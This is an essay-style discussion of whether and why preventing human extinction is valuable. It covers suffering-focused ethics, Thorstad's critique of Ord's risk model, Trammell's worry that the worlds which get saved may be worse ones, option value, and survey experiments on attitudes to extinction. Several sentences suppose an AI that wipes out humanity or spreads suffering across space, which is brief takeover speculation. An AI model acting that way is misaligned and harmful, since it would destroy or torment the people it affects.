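If future people's lives are bad, concern for them counts against survival. The tiny cut in risk that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives would then add 100 million bad lives, and a larger future population would make the outcome worse.

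Pessimism about the present doesn't by itself count against preventing extinction. But a person who thinks life is bad now and will stay bad lacks the main reason to prevent extinction, and may even have a reason to welcome it. A dark view of the world might still spur someone to work harder on reducing existential risk, but it is unlikely to justify that work.

One reason is that most of the catastrophes people worry about would be horrible to live through. Someone who thinks nobody should have children can still want to spare eight billion people radiation sickness, famine and early death. This is a good reason to prevent a nuclear war, whether or not anyone would survive it, but it gives no reason to object to Temkin's pill. A pessimist who simply added up harms might also find this reason too weak. If each of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives were a serious harm, preventing them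 could outweigh eight billion early deaths, and such a pessimist would seem to have to let an approaching asteroid hit.

A pessimist can avoid part of this conclusion by accepting that it is wrong to impose a catastrophe on people, whatever later suffering it prevents. On Finneron-Burns's account, the victims of a nuclear war could object on their own behalf, whether or not future lives would be good. This justifies preventing extinction caused by war, engineered plague or recklessness with a new technology. It applies less clearly to an asteroid, since no one would be imposing the catastrophe, although people may owe it to each other to deflect the asteroid if they can.

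Other pessimists worry more about s-risks, which are risks of astronomical suffering. *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) describes moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that they also value other things. Wolf's theory, which the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses, is stricter. It ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Views like these are downside-focused if, in practice, they mainly favour making bad outcomes less likely over making very good ones more likely. The bad outcomes could also involve inequality or violated preferences.

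Suppose that 99% of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people have wonderful lives and 1% live in agony. On the total view this could be a very good future, but it contains 100 trillion terrible lives, about 12,500 for every person alive today. Extinction would prevent all of them. People with downside-focused values therefore have more reason to improve the future than to ensure that humanity survives. They might try to reduce hatred between groups, prevent conflicts between great powers, or persuade people to care about the suffering of animals and other minds.

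Some ways of reducing extinction risk could still appeal to them. A war or pandemic that killed most people might only delay humanity's spread into space, and the civilisation that eventually recovered might have worse values. An AI that wiped out humanity could colonise space itself and create vast numbers of suffering minds if they were useful for its goals. Building AI that cares about suffering could prevent both extinction and an s-risk. But an AI whose values were slightly wrong might cause more suffering than one with no interest in human values.

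*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people with many different moral views can agree on preventing vast disasters that leave many victims very badly off. People who prioritise s-risks also have reason to cooperate in return, since so many others want humanity to survive and their own view of suffering could be mistaken. At the least, this is a reason not to increase the risk of extinction, and it may also justify supporting some work to reduce that risk as part of a fair compromise.

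Finally, someone who thinks most lives today are bad may expect later lives to be good, as the doctor in 1820 could have done. If good lives add value and enough of them follow, this hope justifies preventing extinction as well as improving the future. But several generations may have to live badly first. Benatar would not accept this, because he thinks the happiness of people who need never have existed can't compensate for anyone's suffering. Others could accept it if the bad period were short enough, but they would need grounds for expecting it to end.

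## Ord and Thorstad's model: how a good world and a high risk change the value of prevention

The value of preventing extinction depends on how good later centuries would be and how many humanity would survive to see. Toby Ord combined the two in a simple model in an appendix to *The Precipice*. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this model to argue that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is and will remain, the harder it is to claim that reducing the danger has astronomical value. He doesn't challenge the total view or expected value, because he wants to persuade people who accept both.

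### Why the risk cancels out

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. Call the expected value of the whole future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, which is again worth V:

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

V = v(1 − r) / r

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and don't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + V, which comes to v/r, so the gain is

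f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. A 10% cut gains a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is high or low:

| Risk in every century | Extra chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v | 4v rises to 4.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v | 49v rises to 49.1v |

In the riskier world, the cut in risk is ten times as likely to save humanity, but survival is worth only a tenth as much because another disaster will probably follow soon.

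The gain from cutting risk is proportional to v, the value of a century, so if every century were twice as good, the same cut would gain twice as much. If lives were bad on balance in every century, as Benatar thinks, v would be negative and the cut would do harm. With v at −1 and a risk of 20%, it would lower the value of the future from −4 to −4.1. Prevention is therefore more valuable in a better world, but risk pessimism alone doesn't make it more valuable.

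The later centuries together matter more than this one. Suppose that this century is worth −v and every later one is worth v, with a risk of 20% throughout. Surviving this century is then worth −v + 4v = 3v, and the 10% cut still gains 0.06v. If this century is worth v and every later one is worth −v, the cut loses 0.06v. Someone who is pessimistic only about the present can therefore have a good reason to prevent extinction.

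### Fixed cuts

People often think of a cut in risk as a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of d points gains d × v/r, so it is worth less when the lasting risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, whereas cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v. The model measures only the benefit, though a point may be easier to remove from a large risk than from a small one.

Bostrom's arithmetic looks very different on this model. He valued a cut of one in 100 million at 100 million lives, assuming a population of one billion for a billion years. If the cut applies only to this century and every century carries a 20% risk, it is worth

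10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> lives ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's version works only if the future is very safe. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century.

People today might also be able to reduce the risk in later centuries. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a 10% cut in every century, to 18%, would gain only 0.56v. A 90% cut, to 2%, would gain 45v, but Thorstad doubts that any institution founded now could sustain the larger cut for millions of years.

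Ten billion people together live a trillion years in a century, so a tenth of a century's value (0.1v) is still worth 100 billion years of life. Thorstad disputes the claim that even tiny cuts in risk have astronomical value. On the simple model, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of its original level would be worth one year of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

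### The time of perils

Ord's estimate of one in six covers only the next hundred years, and he doesn't claim that every later century will be as dangerous. Many people who think the current risk is high accept the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself, but if it learns to control that power, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

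Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ 0.001 = 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by 10% adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so it gains 20v, 200 times as much as before. If this century's risk were only 2%, the same 10% cut would gain 2v. A high risk makes prevention more valuable in this case because the risk is temporary.

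The gain is smaller if the danger lasts longer or falls by less. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century throughout the perilous period. The figures for two centuries or more are Thorstad's. The first column applies his formula to a single century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of peril | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
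| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend and she can expect a long, happy life afterwards, she should put great effort into surviving it. If it will last a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

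Thorstad first presented the argument to a wider audience in a forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where one reader worked out that a higher risk strengthens the case for prevention if the perilous period is shorter than 1/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. With Ord's estimate of one in six, that means less than 600 years.

### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs more support than its defenders have given it. They say the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. He examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall anyway.

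Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. He considers greater unity among nations, which would make governments care about everyone a catastrophe might kill. But if the world united, a government now responsible for 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many to care about, and the governments of India and China, which each have more than 15%, would have less than seven times as many. Even if the risk fell twentyfold, a 20% risk would become 1%, which is still too high for prevention to have astronomical value. Governments could also become more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

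Another hope is that societies will spend more on safety as they get richer. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which extends earlier work by Jones, they do so because richer people have more to lose by dying, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who consider the risk high blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. And countries may spend too little, because each would prefer the others to pay.

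Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord thinks natural causes account for very little of the risk. Thorstad suspects that people who could infect everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could also get it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably many centuries away, and the period of peril has to be short.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI will end the danger, which many of his critics consider the strongest. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence at most once, because superintelligence is either impossible or something people survive or fail to survive when it arrives. If it turned out to be benign, it might also neutralise the other threats. That last step matters a great deal because Ord puts the risk from human causes other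 than AI at about 8.6% over the next hundred years. If that risk continued in every later century, a 10% cut in a 20% risk now would gain only about 0.23v. One reader of Thorstad's post added that such an AI would have to keep good values for millions of years and cooperate with AIs in distant settlements.

In a reply to Thorstad that appears in *Duration of the time of perils*, Carl Shulman says he thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap sensors and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, and AI systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He argues that Thorstad would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity won't reach such a stable state, while he himself thinks the chance that it will is over 50%.

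### How much does a small chance count?

Thorstad replies that an unusual claim needs a positive argument. According to the hypothesis, the risk was fairly low, rose sharply, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that, and he suggests that without further evidence the hypothesis deserves a probability below one in a million. He also warns that the danger might return from time to time. If one century in every hundred carried a 20% risk and the others carried none, humanity could expect to last only about 500 centuries.

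One of his readers found such a low probability absurd and offered him a bet at 2,000 to 1. This reader argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, or humans would probably not be here. It could now stay high or fall again, and neither outcome would be surprising enough to almost rule out in advance. The reader added that someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century wouldn't expect the world to be as dangerous as it is now. Another reader replied that the sleeper would already know humanity had survived, which is evidence that the risk was lower than people feared.

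Long survival can be strong evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people think the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% in every century. Humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so people still alive then should be about 90% confident that they live in the safer world. But this doesn't make prevention astronomically valuable. Cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.1v in both worlds, so the expected gain is the same however likely each one is. The gain is large only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later, so defenders of astronomical value can't combine the high risk of one possible world with the long future of another.

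But even a modest chance of such a world may be enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. In the first case, a 10% cut gains 20,000v, so the average gain is about 200v. If the risk could fall only to 0.1%, the average would be 0.3v. The average depends much more on the lowest plausible risk than on the most likely one. Shulman compares this with the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate largely determines the value placed on the distant future.

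In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked other forum members for a good answer to Thorstad. That December, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied that Thorstad's corrections take only a few zeros off a number that has dozens. One estimate puts the possible future population at 10<sup>52</sup>, and even a 0.01% chance that it is right gives an expected population of 10<sup>48</sup>. Chappell similarly argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high.

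Thorstad accepts that a moderately small chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would often give prevention astronomical value. He sees his argument as one of several that each lower the estimate by some orders of magnitude, along with doubts about moral theory and about whether the future will be good. He is right that the case for astronomical value depends heavily on the hypothesis, but near-certainty that it is false is hard to justify. Anyone who accepts expected value reasoning even for tiny chances of enormous gains will therefore probably side with his critics. Someone who distrusts such reasoning has good reason to hesitate, since nobody knows how low the risk could go or whether it would stay there.

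### What the model leaves out

Thorstad calls the assumption that every century has the same value "bonkers". If this century were worth v, the tenth ten times as much, the hundredth 100 times as much, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain 0.5v at a lasting risk of 20% per century and 5v at 2%. If value grew with the square of time, the gains would be 4.5v and 495v. A brighter future makes prevention more valuable, but lasting risk then removes a larger share of that value, because the best centuries come last. The model also gives each century a single value, though people may be very unsure how good the future will be.

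The model treats every catastrophe as extinction, which leaves a value of zero. Thorstad doubts that including other catastrophes would strengthen the case for prevention, but a sufficiently bad dystopia would. If failure led to a lasting tyranny worth −5v instead of extinction, cutting a 20% risk by two percentage points would gain 0.2v instead of 0.1v.

How people die makes no difference in the model either. A nuclear war and a peaceful end to births are equally bad if they cut off the same future, and both count as improvements if v is negative. A pessimist who wants to spare people radiation sickness therefore has a reason to prevent nuclear war that isn't in the formula.

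People who care only about those alive today should calculate the value of prevention differently. If extinction would kill eight billion people, cutting this century's risk by a tenth saves 160 million lives in expectation when the risk is 20%, but only 16 million when it is 2%. For them, a higher risk makes the same proportional cut more valuable, however dangerous later centuries are. Thorstad grants that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of present people alone, and says his argument does little to weaken the case for those efforts.

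## Trammell's question: is the world that needs saving worth saving?

Thorstad's calculations give a century the same value however dangerous the world is. But whatever makes a world dangerous might also make it a worse place to live. Preventing a catastrophe matters only in a world that would otherwise have suffered one, so the economist Philip Trammell (2018) asks in *Which World Gets Saved* how good the future would be in those worlds. Even if the future is very valuable on average, the worlds that need saving could be worse than average. Trammell reports that neither Toby Ord nor William MacAskill had thought of this before he discussed it with them.

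### A careful world and a reckless one

Nobody knows how peaceful human beings can become. Trammell contrasts a hopeful possibility, that violence will keep declining until it disappears, with a grim one, that anger will go on producing torture and world wars even in the best conditions. If the future would be very good in the first case and very bad in the second, the risk that humanity will destroy itself in a war would be a consolation, because such a war would be more likely in the second case and would prevent the very bad future.

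Someone who thought the hopeful possibility more likely might want to deflect asteroids, which would hit peaceful and violent worlds alike. But the same person might oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to prevent nuclear war, because a disproportionate share of the worlds it saved would be violent.

The point also applies when every possible future is good. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A careful world and a reckless world are equally likely, we don't know which one we live in, and somebody can halve the risk of extinction:

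| | Careful world | Reckless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Extra chance of survival | 1 point | 20 points | 10.5 points |
| Gain | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the average cut in risk by the average value gives 10.5% × 60 = 6.3, about two and a half times the correct figure. This is too high because nearly all the extra survival happens in the reckless world, where the future is worth less. The futures the work saves are worth about 24 on average, not 60.

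If the reckless world's future were worth −5, halving the risk would gain nothing, although the average future would still be worth 47.5. If that world's future were worth −20, halving the risk would do harm. So a person can expect the future to be good and still have reason to doubt a particular way of protecting it. In the original example, an asteroid defence that cut the risk by one point in both worlds would gain 0.6, whereas halving the risk gains only about 0.24 per point removed.

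The correction can also go the other way, depending on why the world is dangerous. If the inventiveness that made a world dangerous would also make its future very good, the dangerous world might be the one worth 100 and the safe one worth 20. Halving the risk would then gain 10.1.

### What the danger reveals

One reader of Trammell's post pointed out that much of the risk comes from accidents. A faulty radar that nearly starts a war is little evidence of how violent people will be in a thousand years. Trammell accepted this and said there may be little difference between the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work and deflecting asteroids after all.

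Another reader argued that human nature isn't fixed. Someone who would have started a war this decade is evidence about what people are like now, but over centuries societies may learn to temper violence, perhaps even by changing human biology. The reader compared humanity to a child whom we might trust with scissors but not with an assault rifle, and argued that it would be perverse to leave the child with the gun because any accident would prove the child had always been reckless. This is a reason to value the reckless world's future in the illustration at more than 20. If that future would eventually be as good as the careful world's, halving the risk would gain 10.5.

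How people prevent the catastrophe also affects what kind of world survives. Missile interceptors could save a reckless world without making it less reckless. A campaign to make people more compassionate reduces the danger only if it works, so any world it saves has already become better. Trammell sees this as an advantage of trying to widen the range of beings people care about.

He also asks whether our own efforts count as evidence. If people choose to work on preventing catastrophe, that is some sign that humanity is careful. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, lets a person consider this sign when deciding whether to help. Causal decision theory leaves it out, because one person's decision to help doesn't make everyone else careful. Trammell doesn't say which theory is right.

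### Fearing people and trusting them

The forum post *How I learned to stop worrying and love X-risk* puts the worry more bluntly. Many people work on existential risk because they think humanity is inventing destructive technology faster than it is learning to use it wisely. Yet they expect the future to be good because morality has progressed, or because wiser descendants will decide whether civilisation should expand. If recent generations have created more dangerous situations than earlier ones, perhaps morality has gone backwards. The post argues that medical advances and falling poverty don't show that the future will be good, though it doesn't claim that the future will be bad.

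A person can consistently fear what people will do in the next fifty years and trust what their descendants will do in the next five thousand. Parents can likewise worry about a teenage driver and still expect him to become a sensible middle-aged man, but they have seen other teenagers grow up, and we have no comparable precedent for humanity.

The record of moral progress is the closest thing to evidence that the world is worth saving. Violence, oppression and extreme poverty have all declined over the last few centuries. But most of the benefit has gone to humans, and factory farming has grown over the same period. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any artificial minds that people come to regard as tools. It is also unclear whether people have become much happier. In the United States, the General Social Survey has found little change in reported happiness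 since 1972, apart from a dip during Covid. Humanity's destructive power has also grown over those centuries, so the trend supports only moderate optimism.

Another reply is that the danger often comes from poor coordination rather than bad aims. Two countries may each build a weapon that both wish nobody had, because neither dares to be without it. They need a treaty they can enforce, and their predicament is little evidence of what they would do with a safe future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, add that a civilisation would probably have to coordinate well to avoid extinction for long enough to settle space.

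This is a good answer for arms races, but it doesn't cover every kind of harm. People who buy factory-farmed meat don't want to hurt the animal. The harm comes from indifference, and no treaty among the buyers would stop it unless they started to care. Better coordination among the powerful could leave powerless beings just as badly off, or make it easier to exploit them.

### Can survivors decide later?

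Perhaps we don't have to judge the future now. If humanity survives, our descendants can study the question and decide not to settle space if they conclude it would be bad. Extinction would permanently remove that choice. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value, and it seems to favour survival even if we have no idea whether the future will be good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is real but fairly modest. Our descendants would have to make a better decision than we could, through better values or a better understanding of what settling space would involve. They would also have to act on that decision despite strong economic pressure, and stop any single group from setting out anyway. People who could do all this would probably settle space fairly decently if they did go. Most of the really bad futures have indifferent or malicious rulers, who wouldn't call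 off settlement. In a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07.

The argument fails for bad futures in which nobody will use the option to stop. In another invented example, there is a 60% chance of a future worth 100, a 10% chance of one worth −50 whose people could recognise this and stop in time, and a 30% chance of one worth −50 whose rulers don't care. Without any option to stop, the expected value is 60 − 5 − 15 = 40. If the people in the second future stop, which brings its value up to zero, the expected value rises to 45. The remaining loss of 15 comes entirely from the third future.

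*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023) makes the same point with a question: if the inhabitants of a dystopia were able and willing to reflect carefully and coordinate to end it, why would it be so dystopian? The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who says the main worry is that things will go wrong by accident and pass a point of no return, not that careful, well-meaning thinkers will control the future. Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later generations may discover considerations that change how people should think about future suffering.

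One commenter on the post observed that keeping options open works best when you are the person who will choose. Humanity might choose harsh retribution, or accept an enormous risk of suffering for the sake of enormous gains. This also limits how well option value works as a reply to the charge about fear and trust, because the argument depends on our descendants using their power well, which the person making the charge doubts. The post recommends putting some resources into preventing the worst futures in advance, but it doesn't recommend letting extinction happen.

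### Estimating how good the future will be

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated in several ways whether survival would be good. They first imagined present-day humanity spreading to other planets, along with farmed and wild animals. The result was positive when their model weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when it used the square root of that number. A bee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a bee counts as 1/86,000 of a person under the first method and about 1/300 under the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had little confidence in the other assumptions either, and changing those could reverse the result again.

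Brauner and Grosse-Holz then asked what powerful descendants would want. Some might want what we would want after long, careful reflection, and others might want things we consider neutral. It would be an odd coincidence if they wanted exactly what we consider bad, since they could want so many other things. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect deliberate action to create more good than harm.

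The argument is weakest on side effects, because future people might create vast numbers of conscious digital workers without caring how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that other people would create minds designed for happiness, which could produce far more well-being than the workers would produce suffering with the same resources. They conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most moral views that focus on welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

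They also consider that if humans died out, another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, and might do it worse. Suppose you expect humanity's future to be worth −10, and extinction would leave a 50% chance of another civilisation with a future worth −30. Extinction then has an expected value of −15, so survival is better by 5. Even someone who expects humanity's future to be bad on balance can therefore have a reason to prevent extinction, if the likely replacement would be bad enough.

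Others have reached gloomier answers. One researcher scored the arguments on each side, from the historical decline in violence to the possibility that disvalue is easier to produce than value, and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are personal judgements about overlapping arguments, so they mainly show how easily thoughtful people can disagree.

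In a training exercise, five people tried to rebut Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion. Most still gave at least even odds that preventing extinction is good. The exception gave only a 30% chance that pressing a button that lowered the risk and changed nothing else would be good, but a 75% chance that actual work on extinction risk is good overall. Much of the difference came from AI safety research, which might prevent astronomical suffering as well as extinction. All five were fairly new to the subject, so their figures are weak evidence, but the distinction between the button and the actual work is important. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise attribute much of the work's value to the peace and international cooperation it can promote.

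Even if the future would be good on average, some people would refuse to risk a bad one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that an effort to secure a long, happy future also makes a long, miserable one more likely, because it might make the future long without making it happy. Suppose that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the chance of a happy future and 0.1 to the chance of a miserable one. Most people would accept that, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might not.

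### Improving the future instead

If the future could only be wonderful or worthless, the best way to help later generations would be to make the worthless outcomes less likely. Bostrom has recommended a similar rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who want to improve the long-term future shouldn't follow it.

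The paper imagines that terrorists will soon be able to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The total effect is

(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) × K<sub>0</sub> + P<sub>1</sub> × (K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>0</sub>)

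where P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the subscripts stand for acting (1) and doing nothing (0). If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the effect is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Maxipok considers only the first term and recommends the government.

The rule would be sound if nearly all likely futures fell into two clusters, one very good and one close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care about it, or refuse to listen to the arguments. People in a free society could also become very rich and spend their wealth on endless temples to a false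 god.

Another defence of Maxipok is that value has an upper limit, so a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace would already be close to the best possible outcome. Most surviving civilisations might reach that level. But misery doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With some 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering could then outweigh any possible good. In that case survival would have negative expected value, and the argument would not support Maxipok.

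The best use of resources might instead be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this. In a survey it cites, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which fits the idea that the best things are far better than the rest. But few people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years.

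Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide up the resources. If one group uses 10% of them in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future has about 10% of its possible value. Raising the first group's share to 11% would be worth as much as a large cut in the risk of extinction, though it wouldn't prevent any catastrophe. This objection is persuasive because it doesn't require settling what the best use is.

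But improvements to the future have to last. If the effects of wars, laws and changes in values all fade over thousands of years, only survival matters in the long run. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first groups to claim distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. It considers some lock-in of this kind this century at least as likely as extinction. Anyone who finds that far-fetched has less reason to abandon Maxipok.

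*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), a supplement to MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, approximates the value of the future as the product of two factors. Surviving is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and Flourishing is the value of the future if it does. For example, if the chance of survival is 80% and the future would achieve 10% of what is possible, the product is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10%, whereas doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

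The comparison doesn't show whether it is easier to raise the chance of survival or the value of the future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks improving the future matters more than survival and gets less attention, but is probably harder. He gives the two roughly the same priority. They can also affect each other, as Trammell's earlier point implies. In the example with careful and reckless worlds, halving the risk raises the chance of survival from 79% to 89.5%, but lowers the average value of a surviving future from about 70 to 64, because more reckless worlds survive.

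### Caring about the people who come later

A person who would give up a walk so that Carlsmith's Michael could live presumably also cares what kind of world Michael is born into. Concern for future people is therefore a reason to improve their lives as well as to ensure that they exist. It favours preventing extinction only if life would be good enough in the worlds that the effort saves, and it may sometimes favour other work more. Someone who holds the neutrality intuition can also want to improve the lives of whoever will exist.

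The source of the danger matters especially to a risk pessimist with this motive. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in six because she thinks people are cruel, she has a reason to expect less of the survivors, but she has much less reason to if she bases the same figure on false alarms and arms races. A pessimist who thinks people are cruel can still value prevention if she expects them to become kinder, or if the work itself helps to make them kinder.

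None of this affects someone who wants to prevent a nuclear war for the sake of people alive today, since those people have as much to lose in a reckless world as in a careful one.

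## The extinction experiments: how the picture of the future changes people's judgement

People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations usually expect those generations to live well. Psychologists have tested whether the public's judgements about extinction also depend on the kind of future they imagine. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the British and American public, to Oxford students, and to people who already considered existential risk the most important cause.

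The researchers first surveyed 183 Americans, and 78% called human extinction bad. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Generally optimistic people also judged extinction to be worse, but that correlation was weaker, at 0.32. Neither correlation shows that hope for the future changes people's judgement, because someone who loves life might expect a good future and hate the thought of extinction for the same reason. The researchers needed an experiment to separate these explanations.

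### Five versions of Parfit's question

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Parfit's smaller war killed 99%, but the researchers lowered the figure to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues count a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if she chooses the second. Someone who counts only deaths would choose the first, because it involves four times as many.

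The researchers randomly gave each of 1,251 British and 855 American participants one of five versions:

- The plain version described only the three outcomes.
- The zebra version replaced people with zebras.
- In the sterilisation version nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.
- The reminder version asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but said nothing about how good that future would be.
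- In the utopia version, humanity survived for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. After the smaller catastrophe, it first recovered and then reached the same future.

The students and the people committed to existential risk saw only the plain or the utopia version. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

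| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebra | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

These percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 17% of the British participants who read the plain version. A participant who agreed with Benatar might have ranked extinction best and so never reached the second question. The pattern holds when these people are included. Of all the British participants in each group, 19% found extinction uniquely bad after reading the plain version, 39% after the reminder and 67% after the utopia version.

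### The victims and the lost future

Parfit was right about how most people would answer. The plain question mentions only deaths, and Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they focus on the immediate harm.

The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken this focus, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The American evidence on sterilisation is weaker, because the rise from 19% to 29% was not quite statistically significant. The zebra result might also be due to conservation campaigns, which have taught people to think of zebras as a species worth saving, while few people are used to thinking of humans that way.

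The sterilisation version is close to Scheffler's infertile world, and most participants still thought that the first 80% mattered more than the last 20%. This is somewhat at odds with Scheffler's expectation that the end of births would strike people as a catastrophe of a different kind. But participants had only a one-line description to help them imagine such a world, and mass sterility would be a misfortune for billions of living people who want children.

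The reminder raised the share by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, even though participants weren't told that the future would be good. Apparently, many people had not been thinking about the future at all. The utopia version raised the share by about another 27 points in each country.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this further rise to the quality of the future. They are probably right about much of it, but the utopia version differed from the reminder in other ways. It described recovery as certain, whereas the reminder called it possible, and it added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. That addition could have influenced a participant who cared about the loss of human culture and not about the number of happy people. A cleaner test would compare the utopia with an equally certain recovery that led to an ordinary future.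 None of the versions described a bad future, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge extinction if they expected later generations to be miserable.

### Is it pessimism?

The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *Human extinction would be a uniquely awful tragedy* (2019), connects people's attitudes toward extinction with pessimism about the future. The experiment gives this idea some support. If people expect the future to be mediocre, losing it may not seem much worse to them than losing 80% of everyone alive. In that case, describing a splendid future should change their answers, and it did.

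But inattention seems to explain about as much as pessimism does. In Britain, roughly half of the total rise came from the reminder alone. The Americans in the first survey expected the future to be slightly better than the present, giving it an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). They were pessimistic only in the sense that they expected the future to fall far short of what it could be.

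The experiment asked people to suppose that humanity would reach a utopia, which someone can do even in a bleak mood. It didn't try to make anyone feel optimistic, but a news report on ScienceAlert took the results to mean that people are more likely to care about extinction when they feel that way.

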